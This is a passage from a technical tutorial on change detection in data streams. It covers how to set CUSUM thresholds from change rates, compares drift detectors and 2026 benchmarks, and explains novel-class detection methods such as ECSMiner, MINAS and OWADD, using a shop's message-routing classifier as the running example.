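If the threshold A is 0.99, the probability that an alarm is false is at most 1%. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee, with p = 0.01 and a shift of one standard deviation, 0.56% of alarms were false and the average delay was 13.9 steps. Raising A to 0.999 reduced the share of false alarms to 0.056% but increased the average delay to 18.6 steps. Shiryaev proved that when his assumptions hold, a test of this form minimises the expected delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

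An alarm needs more evidence when changes are rarer. Suppose the shop sets A to 0.9 and S starts at 0. If the policy changes about once a week, or once in 7,000 messages, ten errors in a row trigger an alarm. If it changes about once a year, 14 are needed. Veeravalli and Banerjee rewrite the rule to show this dependence. Their version adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible shift times, with a small adjustment for the prior, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a/p, where a is A/(1 − A). Going from weekly to yearly shifts divides p by 52, so the sum must be 52 times larger.

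If shifts are frequent and each observation contains very little information, the prior dominates, and the test raises an alarm once enough time has passed, almost regardless of the data.

### Deriving the threshold from the change rate

Halme and Koivunen ran Shiryaev's test with p = 1/1,000 and p = 1/50, but they adjusted both versions to the same false-alarm time. In practice, an operator also has to decide how many false alarms to accept, and the approximations for CUSUM make this a short calculation.

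Let F be the cost of a false alarm, D the cost of each step of delay, p the number of shifts per step, and G the mean time to false alarm. False alarms cost F/G per step. Each shift costs D for every step until its detection, about log(G)/I steps in all. The long-run cost per step is therefore about

F/G + pD log(G)/I

Raising G reduces the cost of false alarms and increases the cost of delay. The derivative with respect to G is −F/G² + pD/(IG), and setting it to zero gives

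G = FI/(pD), so b = log[FI/(pD)]

The best mean time to false alarm, G, is inversely proportional to the change rate, p, while the threshold b changes only with the logarithm of p. If shifts become twice as frequent, b falls by 0.69. The number of real shifts for each false alarm, pG, is FI/D at any change rate. If a false alarm is as bad as 100 steps of delay and I is 0.125, as in Halme and Koivunen's simulation, the operator should accept one false alarm for every 12.5 real shifts.

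| Shifts | Best time to false alarm, G | Threshold, b | Delay, b/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 steps | 125,000 | 11.7 | 94 |
| One per 1,000 steps | 12,500 | 9.4 | 75 |
| One per 200 steps | 2,500 | 7.8 | 63 |
| One per 50 steps | 625 | 6.4 | 51 |

Shiryaev's threshold, a/p, has the same form and equals e^b when a = FI/D. If a is 12.5, the alarm goes off once the probability of a shift reaches about 93%.

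An operator who guesses the change rate wrongly by a factor of two loses little. With one shift per 1,000 steps, a G twice or half the best value raises the cost by 2% to 3%. Larger errors are more harmful on one side. A G ten times too high raises the cost by 13%, but a G ten times too low raises it by 64%. It is safer to set the threshold somewhat too high than somewhat too low, as long as shifts remain rare. (A change rate that is entirely unknown, or that varies, needs methods of its own.)

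At the shop, a false alarm does as much harm as 300 misrouted messages, and each message during the delay adds 0.1 misrouted messages on average, so F/D is 3,000. With one policy change a week, the best threshold is 14.2 and the delay is about 200 messages. If the policy changes only once a year, the best threshold rises to 18.2 and the delay to about 260 messages. That 60-message difference is small next to the 3,000 messages that pass while the shop waits for labels, so faster labels would help far more than a better threshold.

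### How rough these figures are

The calculation treats e^b as the time to false alarm, although it is only a lower bound. David Siegmund's 1985 correction is more accurate, at least for small changes. In the example with I = 0.125, it puts the actual time at about 14 times e^b. The best G stays the same, but a lower threshold is enough to achieve it. With one shift per 1,000 steps, b falls from 9.4 to about 6.8 and the delay from 75 steps to about 51. With one shift per 50 steps, b falls from 6.4 to about 3.8 and the delay from 51 steps to about 27. The simple formula therefore gives the right direction and a cautious starting point, which an operator should adjust by simulation or on past data.

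The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent, that the operator knows both distributions, and that every step of delay does equal harm. Independence matters most when false alarms are meant to be very rare. For yearly policy changes, the optimal rate under the formula is one false alarm in 77 million messages, or about 210 years of the shop's mail. If one customer writes five times about the same parcel, the model may make the same error five times. A few such customers on one day can push W over the threshold, so real false alarms would be far more common than the calculated rate.

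The formula also assumes that the monitor detects each shift and restarts with the correct new f₀ before the next shift arrives. With a delay of 75 steps, this assumption is reasonable if shifts are 1,000 steps apart but fails if they are 50 steps apart.

### When shifts come too often for an alarm

With one shift per 50 steps, the simple formula gives a delay of 51 steps, so on average the next shift comes before the alarm for the last one. The estimated loss is then 1.19D per step, more than the loss of D from a model that is permanently out of date, so the operator would do better to switch the monitor off. With Siegmund's correction, the loss is about 0.70D, which is still poor because the model is out of date about half the time. Using alarms becomes worse than doing nothing when shifts come more often than about once per 60 steps by the simple formula, or about once per 30 with the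 correction.

When shifts are frequent enough, tracking should replace detection, because an estimate with a constant gain starts to move at the first new observation. If the mean moves up or down by half a standard deviation once in 50 steps, an estimate with the best constant gain has an expected squared error of about 0.07. An estimate that waits 27 steps for each alarm has an error above 0.1, even if the new mean is known exactly after every alarm. With one shift per 1,000 steps, and the same assumption in the alarm's favor, the alarm-based estimate is slightly better, with an error of about 0.013 compared with 0.016 for the constant gain.

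The detection delay also determines which changes count as abrupt. If the same rise of half a standard deviation takes ten steps instead of one, CUSUM's alarm comes fewer than ten steps later, so the rise is abrupt for practical purposes. If it takes 500 steps, W tends to fall for the first 250, because the mean is still closer to its old value than to its new one. With b = 9.4, the alarm typically comes about 440 steps after the start, when most of the change is over, whereas a tracker would have followed the rise from the beginning.

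### Page-Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN

Most drift detectors in common use don't require f₀ and f₁. The Page-Hinkley test, the one most similar to CUSUM, subtracts the average so far and a small tolerance δ from each observation, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the sum has risen more than λ above its lowest point. For a stream of errors and correct labels, the shop's CUSUM is the same test with the average fixed at 0.05, a δ of 0.042 and a λ of b/1.21. The tolerance determines how large a rise in the average the test ignores. The threshold λ is measured in excess errors, so the same λ can give very different false-alarm rates on two streams.

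The Drift Detection Method (DDM), described by Gama, Medas and colleagues in *Learning with Drift Detection*, uses statistical confidence limits. It computes the model's error rate since the start and the standard deviation of that rate, and records both values when their sum is lowest. DDM gives a warning when the current sum exceeds the recorded error rate by two recorded standard deviations, and declares a drift at three. The model then learns from scratch on the examples since the warning. The threshold parameter is the number of standard deviations. Gama and colleagues associate three with 99% confidence, but DDM repeats the test after every example, so this figure doesn't give the chance of a false alarm over a whole stream.

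Because DDM averages over the period since its last reset, it detects a shift more slowly after a longer stable period. If the shop's error rate jumps from 5% to 15% after 10,000 messages, DDM needs about 450 more messages to declare a drift, and after a million messages it needs about 4,400. A long quiet period can justify a higher threshold if it suggests that shifts are rare, but DDM's delay grows with the square root of the period's length, while the best delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between shifts.

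Gama and colleagues tested DDM with three kinds of model on eight artificial datasets. DDM often helped a lot when the change was abrupt. On one dataset it reduced a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. On a dataset with gradual change, the same kind of network improved only from 23.3% to 22.5%. On Australian electricity prices, a decision tree with DDM had an error rate of 10.4% on the last day, against 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. Even a search using the test labels found no better starting point for the training data. These results reflect the benefit of discarding old data as well as the quality of the alarms. There is little evidence on false alarms. It comes mainly from one census dataset, presumably stable, on which DDM never declared a drift.

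ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a window of recent observations and considers every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance can explain, it drops the older part. In the basic version, the largest difference it tolerates is

√[log(4n/δ) / (2m)]

where n is the length of the window and 1/m is the sum of 1/(length of the older part) and 1/(length of the newer part). Here δ is a confidence parameter, unrelated to the tolerance in Page-Hinkley. It limits the probability of a false cut at each step, so a smaller δ makes ADWIN more cautious. As Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, emphasise, the user doesn't have to guess how fast the data change, and the method comes with proven limits on false alarms and missed changes. Many systems also use an ADWIN alarm to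 trigger retraining.

| Method | Threshold parameter | Delay after 10,000 stable messages | Delay after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | b = 9.2, total evidence | 130 | 130 |
| Page-Hinkley | λ = 50 excess errors, with δ = 0.005 | 500 | 500 |
| DDM | 3 standard deviations | 450 | 4,400 |
| ADWIN, basic version | δ = 0.002, chance of a false cut | 920 | 1,070 |

These are approximate delays for the shop's jump from 5% to 15% errors, excluding the wait for labels. They can't be used to rank the methods, because the settings lead to different false-alarm rates and CUSUM has the advantage of being given both error rates. ADWIN's basic formula must hold for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. A common refinement uses the observed variance and would cut ADWIN's delay by more than half in this example.

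### How the 2026 benchmarks score alarms

Testing a detector requires streams with known change times and a rule for matching alarms to changes. In two benchmarks from 2026, an alarm counts as true only if it falls within a detection window around a change. The window ends after a maximum delay.

For gradual changes, the benchmark by Iovine and colleagues measures the maximum delay from the start of the change, while *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* measures it from the end. Suppose a change takes 2,000 steps, the maximum delay is 500, and a detector raises its first alarm 1,000 steps into the change. The alarm is false under the first rule and true under the second.

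Iovine and colleagues, who ignore repeated alarms for the same change, also give each detector a composite score. The score is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of changes detected, the share of alarms that are true, and one minus the average delay as a fraction of the maximum. A detector that finds 80% of changes, with a quarter of its alarms false and an average delay of half the maximum, scores 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.30. The score is easy to compare across datasets, but it ignores how much harm a false alarm or a step of delay does. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often changes occur. A detector with one false alarm per 10,000 steps does well on this measure if changes come every 1,000 steps, but badly if they come every 100,000.

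Iovine and colleagues ran ten detectors at their default settings on 16 datasets. ADWIN detected the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but it also gave more false alarms than most. Page-Hinkley and DDM gave few false alarms but were slow. No detector was best on every measure. Gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones.

The other benchmark used seven real datasets. Its designers shuffled each one to remove any existing drift, inserted one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each kind of change. They tuned each of 14 detectors on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of changes detected. The table gives average ranks for abrupt changes, where 1 is best.

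| Detector | Input features reordered | One class relabelled | Some inputs missing | One class rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 2.7 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| STEPD | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| ADWIN | 7.6 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| CUSUM | 11.9 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| DDM | 11.4 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Page-Hinkley | 12.9 | 10.1 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| ABCD(X) | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with a longer record, were the most consistent. CUSUM did only moderately well. This is compatible with Moustakides's proof, which applies only when the distributions are known, and in the benchmark they were not. ABCD(X), which monitors the inputs instead of the errors, was the best at detecting reordered features but among the worst at detecting a relabelled class, because relabelling does not change the inputs.

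Page-Hinkley was among the worst detectors in this benchmark, even after tuning, while Iovine and colleagues found its overall score competitive. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Iovine and colleagues score a detector higher when a smaller share of its alarms are false, and they ignore repeated alarms. In the other benchmark, the basic F1 score can count repeated alarms within a window as additional successes, which favours detectors that fire often. Tuning also accounted for much of STEPD's strong result but did not improve SEED's. A benchmark at default settings therefore compares particular thresholds as much as methods. An operator who faces rarer changes or more harmful false alarms may need a different detector, or the same one with a higher threshold.

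## New classes: how they are detected in a stream

Gradual drift or an abrupt shift can change the right label for an input, but the model still knows that label. A new class, such as the shop's doorbell messages, adds a label that the model lacks. Papers on data streams often call this "concept evolution".

Re-estimating the known classes cannot solve the problem. A model never predicts a label that it does not have, so

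error rate ≥ share of the stream that belongs to new classes

If doorbell messages make up 2% of the stream, the error rate cannot fall below 2%, whatever the gain or window length and however often the shop retrains the model on its three old labels.

### Why an error monitor can miss a new class

Monitoring the model's errors cannot reveal the doorbell messages until their true labels arrive three days later, and it may not reveal them even then. If the form that employees fill in when they close a case offers only the three old categories, they will file doorbell messages under the nearest one, perhaps delivery. Whenever the model also chose delivery, its answer will match the recorded label and count as correct.

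Suppose instead that the form has a doorbell category from the first day. The error rate rises from 5% to 6.9%, because the model gets all the doorbell messages wrong and still mislabels 5% of the rest. The shop's CUSUM can't reliably detect such a small rise, because the shop set it up for a rise to 15%.

The messages themselves provide earlier evidence, since a new class changes P(X). *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) therefore treats a new class as a special case of drift that a detector can look for in unlabelled inputs. The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a detector. In the paper's tests, one baseline rejected every input on which a neural network was less than 90% confident, but it recognised only 54% to 58% of the inputs from new classes, even when these classes were as far from the known ones as the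 test allowed.

### Hard cases

People decide what counts as a category, but most detectors of new classes use only the inputs, so what they flag as a new class does not always match what people would consider one.

A journalist's request for an interview fits none of the shop's categories. It is technically a new class with one member, but a detector cannot distinguish it from a garbled message about a parcel, so most methods report a new class only after several similar inputs have arrived. This delay does the shop little harm, but it would do more in a hospital if the single case were the first patient with a new disease.

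A known class can also split. If the shop divides returns into refunds and exchanges, the model lacks both labels, so both are new classes. Customers still write the same messages, so no method that examines only the messages can detect the split. Conversely, messages can separate into two distinct groups without creating a new class, for example when some customers start sending their returns through an online form but one team still handles all returns.

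Whether an unseen subtype of a known class counts as a new class depends on how finely people divide the categories. Two papers divide the same network traffic records, the KDD Cup 1999 dataset, differently. Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, count 23 classes, made up of normal traffic and 22 types of attack. De Faria, Carvalho and Gama (2015), in *MINAS*, group the same traffic into five. "Smurf" is a type of denial-of-service attack. For a model that knows only other denial-of-service attacks, the first smurf attack is a new class if there are 23 classes, but a variant of a known class if there are five, so a detector that declares it new is correct only under the 23-class division.

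A class can disappear from a stream and return later, as questions to a shop about gift wrapping do every December. The returning class is new to the model only if the model no longer has its label. In that case the model must detect the class again, even though the shop has plenty of old examples.

Finally, a detector that requires a group of examples may miss a new class until it grows. Doorbell messages, for example, are a new class from the first message, even if they make up only 1% of the stream.

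### ECSMiner step by step

Masud and colleagues developed ECSMiner, which later papers often use as a standard of comparison. It treats each input as a point in space, with one dimension for each measured feature, and assumes that points of the same class lie closer to each other than to points of other classes. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled stream into chunks of 2,000 points, train a classifier on each chunk, and keep the best six. For each classifier, group its training points into 50 clusters and store the centre and radius of each. The radius is the distance from the centre to the farthest point. Together, these spheres form the classifier's boundary.
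2. When a new point arrives, check whether it lies inside at least one of the six boundaries. If it does, let the classifiers vote on its label immediately. If it lies outside all six, put it in a buffer of unexplained points.
3. Remove a point from the buffer when it is more than 2,000 steps old, when the boundary of a newly trained classifier covers it, or when its true label turns out to be a known class. If a point has waited 400 steps without a decision, give it a known label.
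4. At most once every 50 steps, score the points in the buffer to find out whether they are closer to each other than to any known class.
5. Declare a new class if more than 50 points have a positive score when compared with each of the six classifiers. Mark these points as new and take them out of the buffer.
6. Use the true labels, which arrive after 1,000 steps in the main tests, to train the next classifier. A new class becomes a known one once a classifier has trained on examples of it.

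The score in step 4 is the q-neighbourhood silhouette coefficient, or q-NSC, where q is 50 by default. For an unexplained point x, let a be its average distance to the q nearest unexplained points. Let b be its average distance to the q nearest points of the closest known class. Then

q-NSC(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score lies between −1 and 1. If a doorbell message is on average 2 units from its unexplained neighbours and 8 units from the nearest delivery messages, it scores (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. A garbled delivery message might be 6 units from other unexplained messages and 5 units from delivery, which gives −0.17. (To save time, ECSMiner groups the buffered points into clusters and scores the clusters.)

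A point enters the buffer only if it lies outside all six boundaries, because points of a known class can fall outside a single boundary through noise, drift or a lack of training data. If the wording of delivery messages drifts slowly, new messages may fall outside the oldest classifier's boundary, but a more recent classifier's boundary usually still includes them.

The 400-step deadline in step 3 is a compromise. A longer deadline gives a group more time to form, and Masud and colleagues found that it reduced the share of new-class points that ECSMiner missed. But the deadline must be shorter than the wait for true labels, because otherwise the operator could wait for the labels instead.

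With these settings, a class that starts at 1% of the stream is too rare to trigger a declaration on its own. The buffer covers the last 2,000 points, about 20 of which belong to the class, and ECSMiner needs more than 50. The class therefore has to reach about 2.5% of the stream. If doorbell messages start at 1% and gain half a percentage point a month, this takes three months. By then, most of the doorbell messages in the buffer will already have a wrong label, since only about ten arrive within any 400 steps.

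Masud and colleagues found that values of q from 20 to 100 worked best, or a minimum share of 1% to 5%. Until a class is that large, ECSMiner can learn about it only from labels. In the paper's tests, every point receives its true label, so a small class would enter the training data within a few thousand steps. Without labels, the class could go undetected for as long as it stayed small.

ECSMiner also discards its oldest classifier as outdated if that classifier is the only one trained on a certain class. If the class later reappears, ECSMiner treats it as new. When two new classes appear at the same time, it marks both simply as "novel" until their labels arrive.

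### ECSMiner's results in 2009

Masud and colleagues compared ECSMiner with OLINDDA, an earlier detector that recognises only one "normal" class. To handle several known classes, they either ran one copy of OLINDDA for each class or treated all known classes as one. A separate set of classifiers then labelled the points that OLINDDA marked as known. The table gives results for decision trees on the network traffic and on a dataset of forest types.

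| Dataset and method | New-class points missed | Known points declared new | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, ECSMiner | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Network traffic, OLINDDA per class | 13.2% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Network traffic, single OLINDDA | 96.9% | 0.03% | 6.7% |
| Forest types, ECSMiner | 0.2% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Forest types, OLINDDA per class | 30.7% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Forest types, single OLINDDA | 70.1% | 0.2% | 8.5% |

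A detector can have a low total error even when it misses nearly all points from new classes. The single copy of OLINDDA missed almost every new attack in the network traffic, yet its total error was only 6.7%, because most points belonged to known classes. On the forest data, ECSMiner missed far fewer new-class points than the other methods but mislabeled more known-class points as new.

These were strong results in 2009, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters tuned the settings for good overall performance and rearranged the forest data so that new classes kept appearing. They reported 0.0% error for a nearest-neighbour version of ECSMiner on an artificial stream in which 5% of the labels were random errors. A classifier cannot predict random errors, so this figure probably excludes them.

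### Room for known classes to move

ECSMiner tolerates drift mainly because it keeps training new classifiers on labelled data. Other methods explicitly account for movement in known classes. They can treat a group of unexplained points near a known class as an extension of that class.

OLINDDA, by Spinosa, de Carvalho and Gama (2009), was one of the first methods for detecting new classes in a stream. It clusters the unexplained points, discards clusters that are too loose or too small, and classifies each remaining cluster as either an extension of the normal class or something new.

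MINAS does the same for several known classes and needs no labels after its initial training. It measures the distance from the centre of a new cluster to the nearest known cluster. If this distance is at most a threshold T, the new cluster gets the known cluster's label. Otherwise, it gets its own label, such as "novelty pattern 1", so MINAS can tell several new classes apart. MINAS also moves clusters that have received no recent points into a "sleep memory" and checks new clusters against them to recognise classes that return.

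T largely determines how MINAS reacts. De Faria and colleagues explain that a small T produces many novelty patterns and a large T produces many extensions. They tested three ways of computing T from the data. On an artificial dataset with 20 classes, their standard rule, based on the spread of the nearest known cluster, worked until about 100,000 observations, when MINAS began to absorb new classes into known ones. With a rule based on the average distance between clusters of the same class, MINAS absorbed every new class.

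De Faria and colleagues also ran a version of ECSMiner that received no labels after the initial training. It cannot extend a known class, so it declares each group of unexplained points new. On the same dataset it had a low error rate but declared many novelty patterns. The error measure favours this behaviour because it matches each pattern to the most common true class in it, so a detector can split one class into 20 patterns without increasing its error.

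*AnyNovel*, a method tested on data from body-worn sensors and phones, surrounds each known cluster with a margin called slack. Points in the slack may belong to a known class that has drifted. To count as a new class, a group must lie outside the slack of every cluster, move away from all known clusters, and then become large, dense and stable enough. If the evidence remains unclear, the system prompts a person for a label. The requirement to move away suits body movements, in which one activity passes into the next, but customer messages don't move from one topic to another in this way.

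An experiment with four activities left one out of the training data and tested whether *AnyNovel* would detect it in recordings of a different person.

| New activity | Share of stream | New-activity points recognised | Known points declared new | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is ever declared new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 5% | 86.5% | 0.2% | 99.2% | 95% |
| Sitting | 24% | 78.5% | 3.2% | 93.1% | 76% |
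| Walking | 26% | 17.2% | 4.3% | 70.4% | 74% |
| Standing | 46% | 87.8% | 56.8% | 61.3% | 54% |

Walking and standing overlap in the sensor data because people often pause while they walk. When walking was new, *AnyNovel* classified most of it as known activities and was less accurate than a detector that never declares anything new. When standing was new, it labelled more than half of the points from known activities as new. The researchers had already tuned the width of the slack by hand for each dataset, so a better width would probably not have solved the problem.

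### Which settings absorb new classes and which invent them

A model underreacts to a new class when it absorbs it into a known one, and overreacts when it declares a known class new because that class has drifted. Suppose new doorbell messages form a cluster 5 units from the delivery messages, and the delivery messages drift by 3 units in a year. If the model keeps its old delivery cluster and allows a slack of 2 units around it, it will declare the drifted delivery messages new before the year is over. With a slack of 6 units, it will absorb the doorbell messages, and with a slack of 4 it will avoid both mistakes.

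A much smaller slack is enough if the model moves its delivery cluster every month, because the messages drift by only 0.25 units between updates. But Mendelson and Lerner (2020) warn in *Online Cluster Drift Detection for Novelty Detection in Data Streams* that if a model updates a cluster after every point, one wrong assignment can lead to the next, while if it waits for a large batch, the cluster goes out of date. Their method updates a cluster each time it has grown by 10%. De Faria and colleagues found that updating after every point worked on a dataset with well-separated classes but failed on the one with 20 classes, some of which overlapped.

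Updating helps only with gradual drift. An abrupt shift of 5 units would move the delivery messages as far from their old cluster as the doorbell messages are, and unlabelled data may not be enough to tell an abrupt shift from a new class.

| Setting | Risks absorbing a new class | Risks declaring a drifted class new |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, or the threshold T | Large | Small |
| Spheres around known data | Few and large | Many and small |
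| Minimum group size, q | Large | Small |
| Classifiers that must agree | Many | Few |
| Updates of known clusters without labels | After every point | Rare |

In ECSMiner's tests on the forest data, raising q to about 200 reduced the number of points from known classes that it declared new, but larger values made it miss new classes. It also missed more new-class points with more than six classifiers, because all the classifiers had to agree.

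Haque, Khan and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Framework for Classification and Novel Class Detection over Evolving Data Streams* that large chunks delay the response to a change, while small ones cause needless retraining in stable periods. Their successor to ECSMiner therefore varies the chunk size. It ends a chunk and trains a new classifier when a monitor detects a change in the classifiers' accuracy or, if labels are scarce, in their confidence.

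### OWADD and its two autoencoders

Komorniczak's method, OWADD, uses two copies of an autoencoder, one for drift and one for new classes. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. Its reconstructions are accurate for inputs that resemble its training data and poor for unfamiliar ones. OWADD trains one autoencoder on the first chunk of the stream, without labels, and then copies it.

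OWADD uses one copy to detect drift. It stores about 1,000 of its earlier reconstruction errors. For each new chunk it runs 15 statistical tests, each of which compares 30 stored errors with 30 errors from the new chunk, all drawn at random. If at least five tests show a significant rise in the errors, OWADD raises an alarm, retrains this copy on the new chunk and empties the store.

The other copy looks for new classes and stays fixed until someone confirms one. OWADD estimates how common each size of reconstruction error was in the first chunk, and marks a point as unknown if errors of its size were rare. It judges each point separately, without waiting for a group. If OWADD retrained both copies after every alarm, they could learn to treat a new class as known before anyone noticed it. Keeping one copy fixed prevents this, but when a known class drifts, its reconstruction errors may grow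 until OWADD marks the whole class as unknown.

Komorniczak tested OWADD on 1,950 synthetic streams, ten for each of 195 combinations of settings. Each stream began with two known classes and had 40,000 points with 50 features, split into chunks of 200 points. Because the data were synthetic, Komorniczak knew exactly when each change occurred and could control how far apart the classes were.

Komorniczak used 1,800 of these streams to test the alarms, counting the arrival of a new class as a drift. The measures were the distance from each alarm to the nearest change, the distance from each change to the nearest alarm, and the mismatch between the numbers of alarms and changes. Among seven detectors that use no labels, OWADD came second and third on the two distances and best on the mismatch, where it was statistically tied with a detector called MD3. The detector whose alarms were closest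 to real changes mostly missed the new classes, so a good result on one measure can be misleading. New classes were harder to detect than drifts in the known classes, especially when they made up a small share of each chunk.

The other 150 streams tested whether each method could tell points in known classes from points in new ones. The table shows the share of each kind that the methods recognised correctly in streams with five new classes.

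| Method | Known, classes close together | New, classes close together | Known, classes far apart | New, classes far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 73% | 47% | 69% | 99.6% |
| MINAS | 97% | 6% | 97% | 80% |
| OWADD | 81% | 42% | 84% | 92% |

MINAS underreacted when the classes were close together, and ECSMiner overreacted when they were far apart. OWADD had the best average rank for balanced accuracy, the mean of the two shares, but its lead over ECSMiner was not statistically significant. Its balanced accuracy was only 61% when the classes were close together, compared with 50% for guessing. ECSMiner and MINAS received labels for the first chunk only, so ECSMiner lacked the regular retraining its design relies on.

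OWADD's marks would be less reliable for a small new class than they were in this test, where the new class made up 20% of the points. Even with the classes far apart, OWADD marked about 16% of known points as unknown. At that rate, about 59% of the marked points are new if 20% of the stream is new, but only about 6% are if 1% of the stream is new.

Komorniczak tuned all the methods on the same kinds of stream before comparing them. The synthetic classes form clusters that may be tidier than those of real classes such as walking and standing. All the drifts were sudden. The 150 streams used to test the recognition of new classes contained no drift in the known classes, so the test could not measure how often the fixed copy mistakes a drifted class for a new one.

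## Telling a new class from a change in a known one

Unfamiliar inputs can come from a new class or from a known class that has changed. Suppose that in October, 5% of the shop's messages mention a flashing blue light, which no earlier message did. Customers may be struggling to connect their new doorbells, in which case the messages form a new class. Or the courier may have introduced parcel lockers with a blue light that flashes when the door jams, so the messages belong to delivery and the change is an input shift. A typical message, "the blue light keeps flashing and nothing happens", fits both explanations.

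### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

The argument that no detector can choose between these explanations from the messages alone has three steps:

1. A new class and an input shift both change P(X), so a change in P(X) is compatible with either.
2. A score that depends only on the input carries no information about the label beyond what the input already carries.
3. Without further assumptions, the same unlabelled data therefore fit both explanations.

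In the shop's case, let Q be the distribution of the blue-light messages. Under both explanations, the new stream has the distribution

new P(X) = 0.95 × old P(X) + 0.05 × Q(X)

Every message from Q has the label "doorbell" if the doorbell explanation is true, and "delivery" if the locker explanation is true. The messages have the same distribution in both cases, and so does anything a detector can calculate from them. A detector that declares a new class 90% of the time when there is one will also do so 90% of the time when there are only lockers. Changing the threshold or collecting more unlabelled messages changes both figures equally.

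An impossibility proof in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) relies on the same fact. Labelled data from before a change and unlabelled inputs from after it do not restrict the new P(Y | X) unless something else links the two periods.

Knowing that the change is one of two simple kinds may not help either. Suppose "I want my money back" has been about returns half the time, and the phrase becomes more common. If the phrase has merely become popular, it is still about returns half the time, but if more customers are returning goods, it is now about returns more often. The same past data and new inputs can therefore imply two different error rates for the same model, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows.

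The size of a new class is also undetermined. Suppose delivery is the only known class, 80% of new messages resemble old delivery messages, and 20% form an unfamiliar cluster. Perhaps 80% of the messages concern delivery and 20% concern doorbells. Perhaps the shares are 60% and 40%, and half the doorbell messages read exactly like delivery messages. Or perhaps all the messages concern delivery and a fifth of them have new wording. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) proves the general result for one known class and one other class. If π is the share of the known class, any smaller share π* fits the data equally well, provided that the other class has the distribution

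[(π − π*) × known class + (1 − π) × other class] / (1 − π*)

### Testing the steps of the argument

A new class usually changes P(X), but not always. For example, splitting returns into refunds and exchanges can leave P(X) unchanged, which gives a detector even less evidence.

The claim about scores holds for any fixed function of the input. The model's own predictions are such a function, so an operator who lacks true labels cannot use them as a substitute. But an employee's judgement, a later outcome or a second source of data, such as the customer's order history, can provide information about the label that the message lacks.

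A score can also draw on knowledge from outside the stream. A large language model trained on doorbell manuals might recognise the blue light and output "doorbell". But it would give the same answer if the courier's lockers had the same light. Its answer is only as reliable as its assumption about which explanation is more plausible.

The conclusion therefore depends on making no further assumptions. Detectors of new classes often work in practice because they rely on such assumptions, and an operator can ask whether these hold for a particular stream.

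### Assumptions that make detection possible

Cluster-based detectors such as ECSMiner assume that a new class forms a group away from the known ones. *TrustLoRA* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025) states a similar assumption, that inputs from new classes and the training distribution occupy different regions, and notes that this makes detection possible. But known classes must also stay out of the unfamiliar region. The parcel lockers violate this condition because they produce delivery messages unlike any in the training data.

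*Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks* (Shang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) makes a more specific assumption, that inputs from a new class produce the network activations farthest from a fixed reference point. The method groups inputs by predicted class, removes a set percentage with the largest distances from that point, and compares the distances of the rest with those of the training data. If the rest match, it attributes the change to a new class, and if they still differ, to drift in a known class. This can work when a known class moves as a whole. But if only a tenth of delivery messages change and these have the largest distances, the method will remove them and wrongly report a new class.

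Another approach assumes that known classes may become more or less common but that each keeps the same distribution of inputs. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) gives conditions under which unlabelled data are then enough to determine the size of a new class. In a simple case, every known class has some inputs that no other class produces. Suppose the phrase "signed for" appears in 10% of delivery messages and in no others. If 4% of new messages contain it, delivery messages make up 40% of the new messages. If similar phrases put billing at 35% and returns at 20%, the remaining 5% must belong to a new class.

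A little gradual drift can make this calculation wrong. Suppose there is no new class and delivery makes up 45% of the stream, but "signed for" now appears in only 8.9% of delivery messages. The phrase still appears in 4% of all messages, so the shop again estimates delivery at 40% and infers a new class that does not exist. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) reviews several assumptions for this setting, including known class proportions and separability, and notes that separability conditions are hard to enforce in practice.

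A limit on the speed of drift can also help. Suppose the shop knows from its records that, in any week, at most 1% of messages in known categories switch to wording never seen before. If 5% of one week's messages form an unfamiliar cluster, known categories can account for at most 1 percentage point, so at least 4 points belong to a new class. A new class that makes up less than 1% of the stream remains ambiguous, because drift could also explain it, and an abrupt shift such as the introduction of lockers breaks the assumed limit.

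The limit must be on how many inputs from known classes can become unfamiliar, or on how far those inputs can move. Limiting the total change in P(X) is not enough, because a small new class and a small input shift can change P(X) by the same amount.

The shop can more easily check whether the customers who mention a blue light have bought a doorbell, or wait for a few labels. Suppose employees would mark 90% of these messages "none of these categories" if they concerned doorbells, but only 5% if they concerned lockers. Each such mark is then 18 times as probable under the doorbell explanation, and three in a row multiply the odds in its favour by about 5,800. With 50 blue-light messages a day, the first day's labels should be enough to show which explanation is right, if the form has a "none of these categories" option.

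### Comparing old and new data with labels

Labels can also reveal changes that involve no new category. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proposes a method that separates a change in the inputs from a change in how labels depend on them:

1. Take equal numbers of labelled examples from the old and the new data and mix them.
2. Train a classifier, called a discriminator, to guess from the input alone whether an example is old or new.
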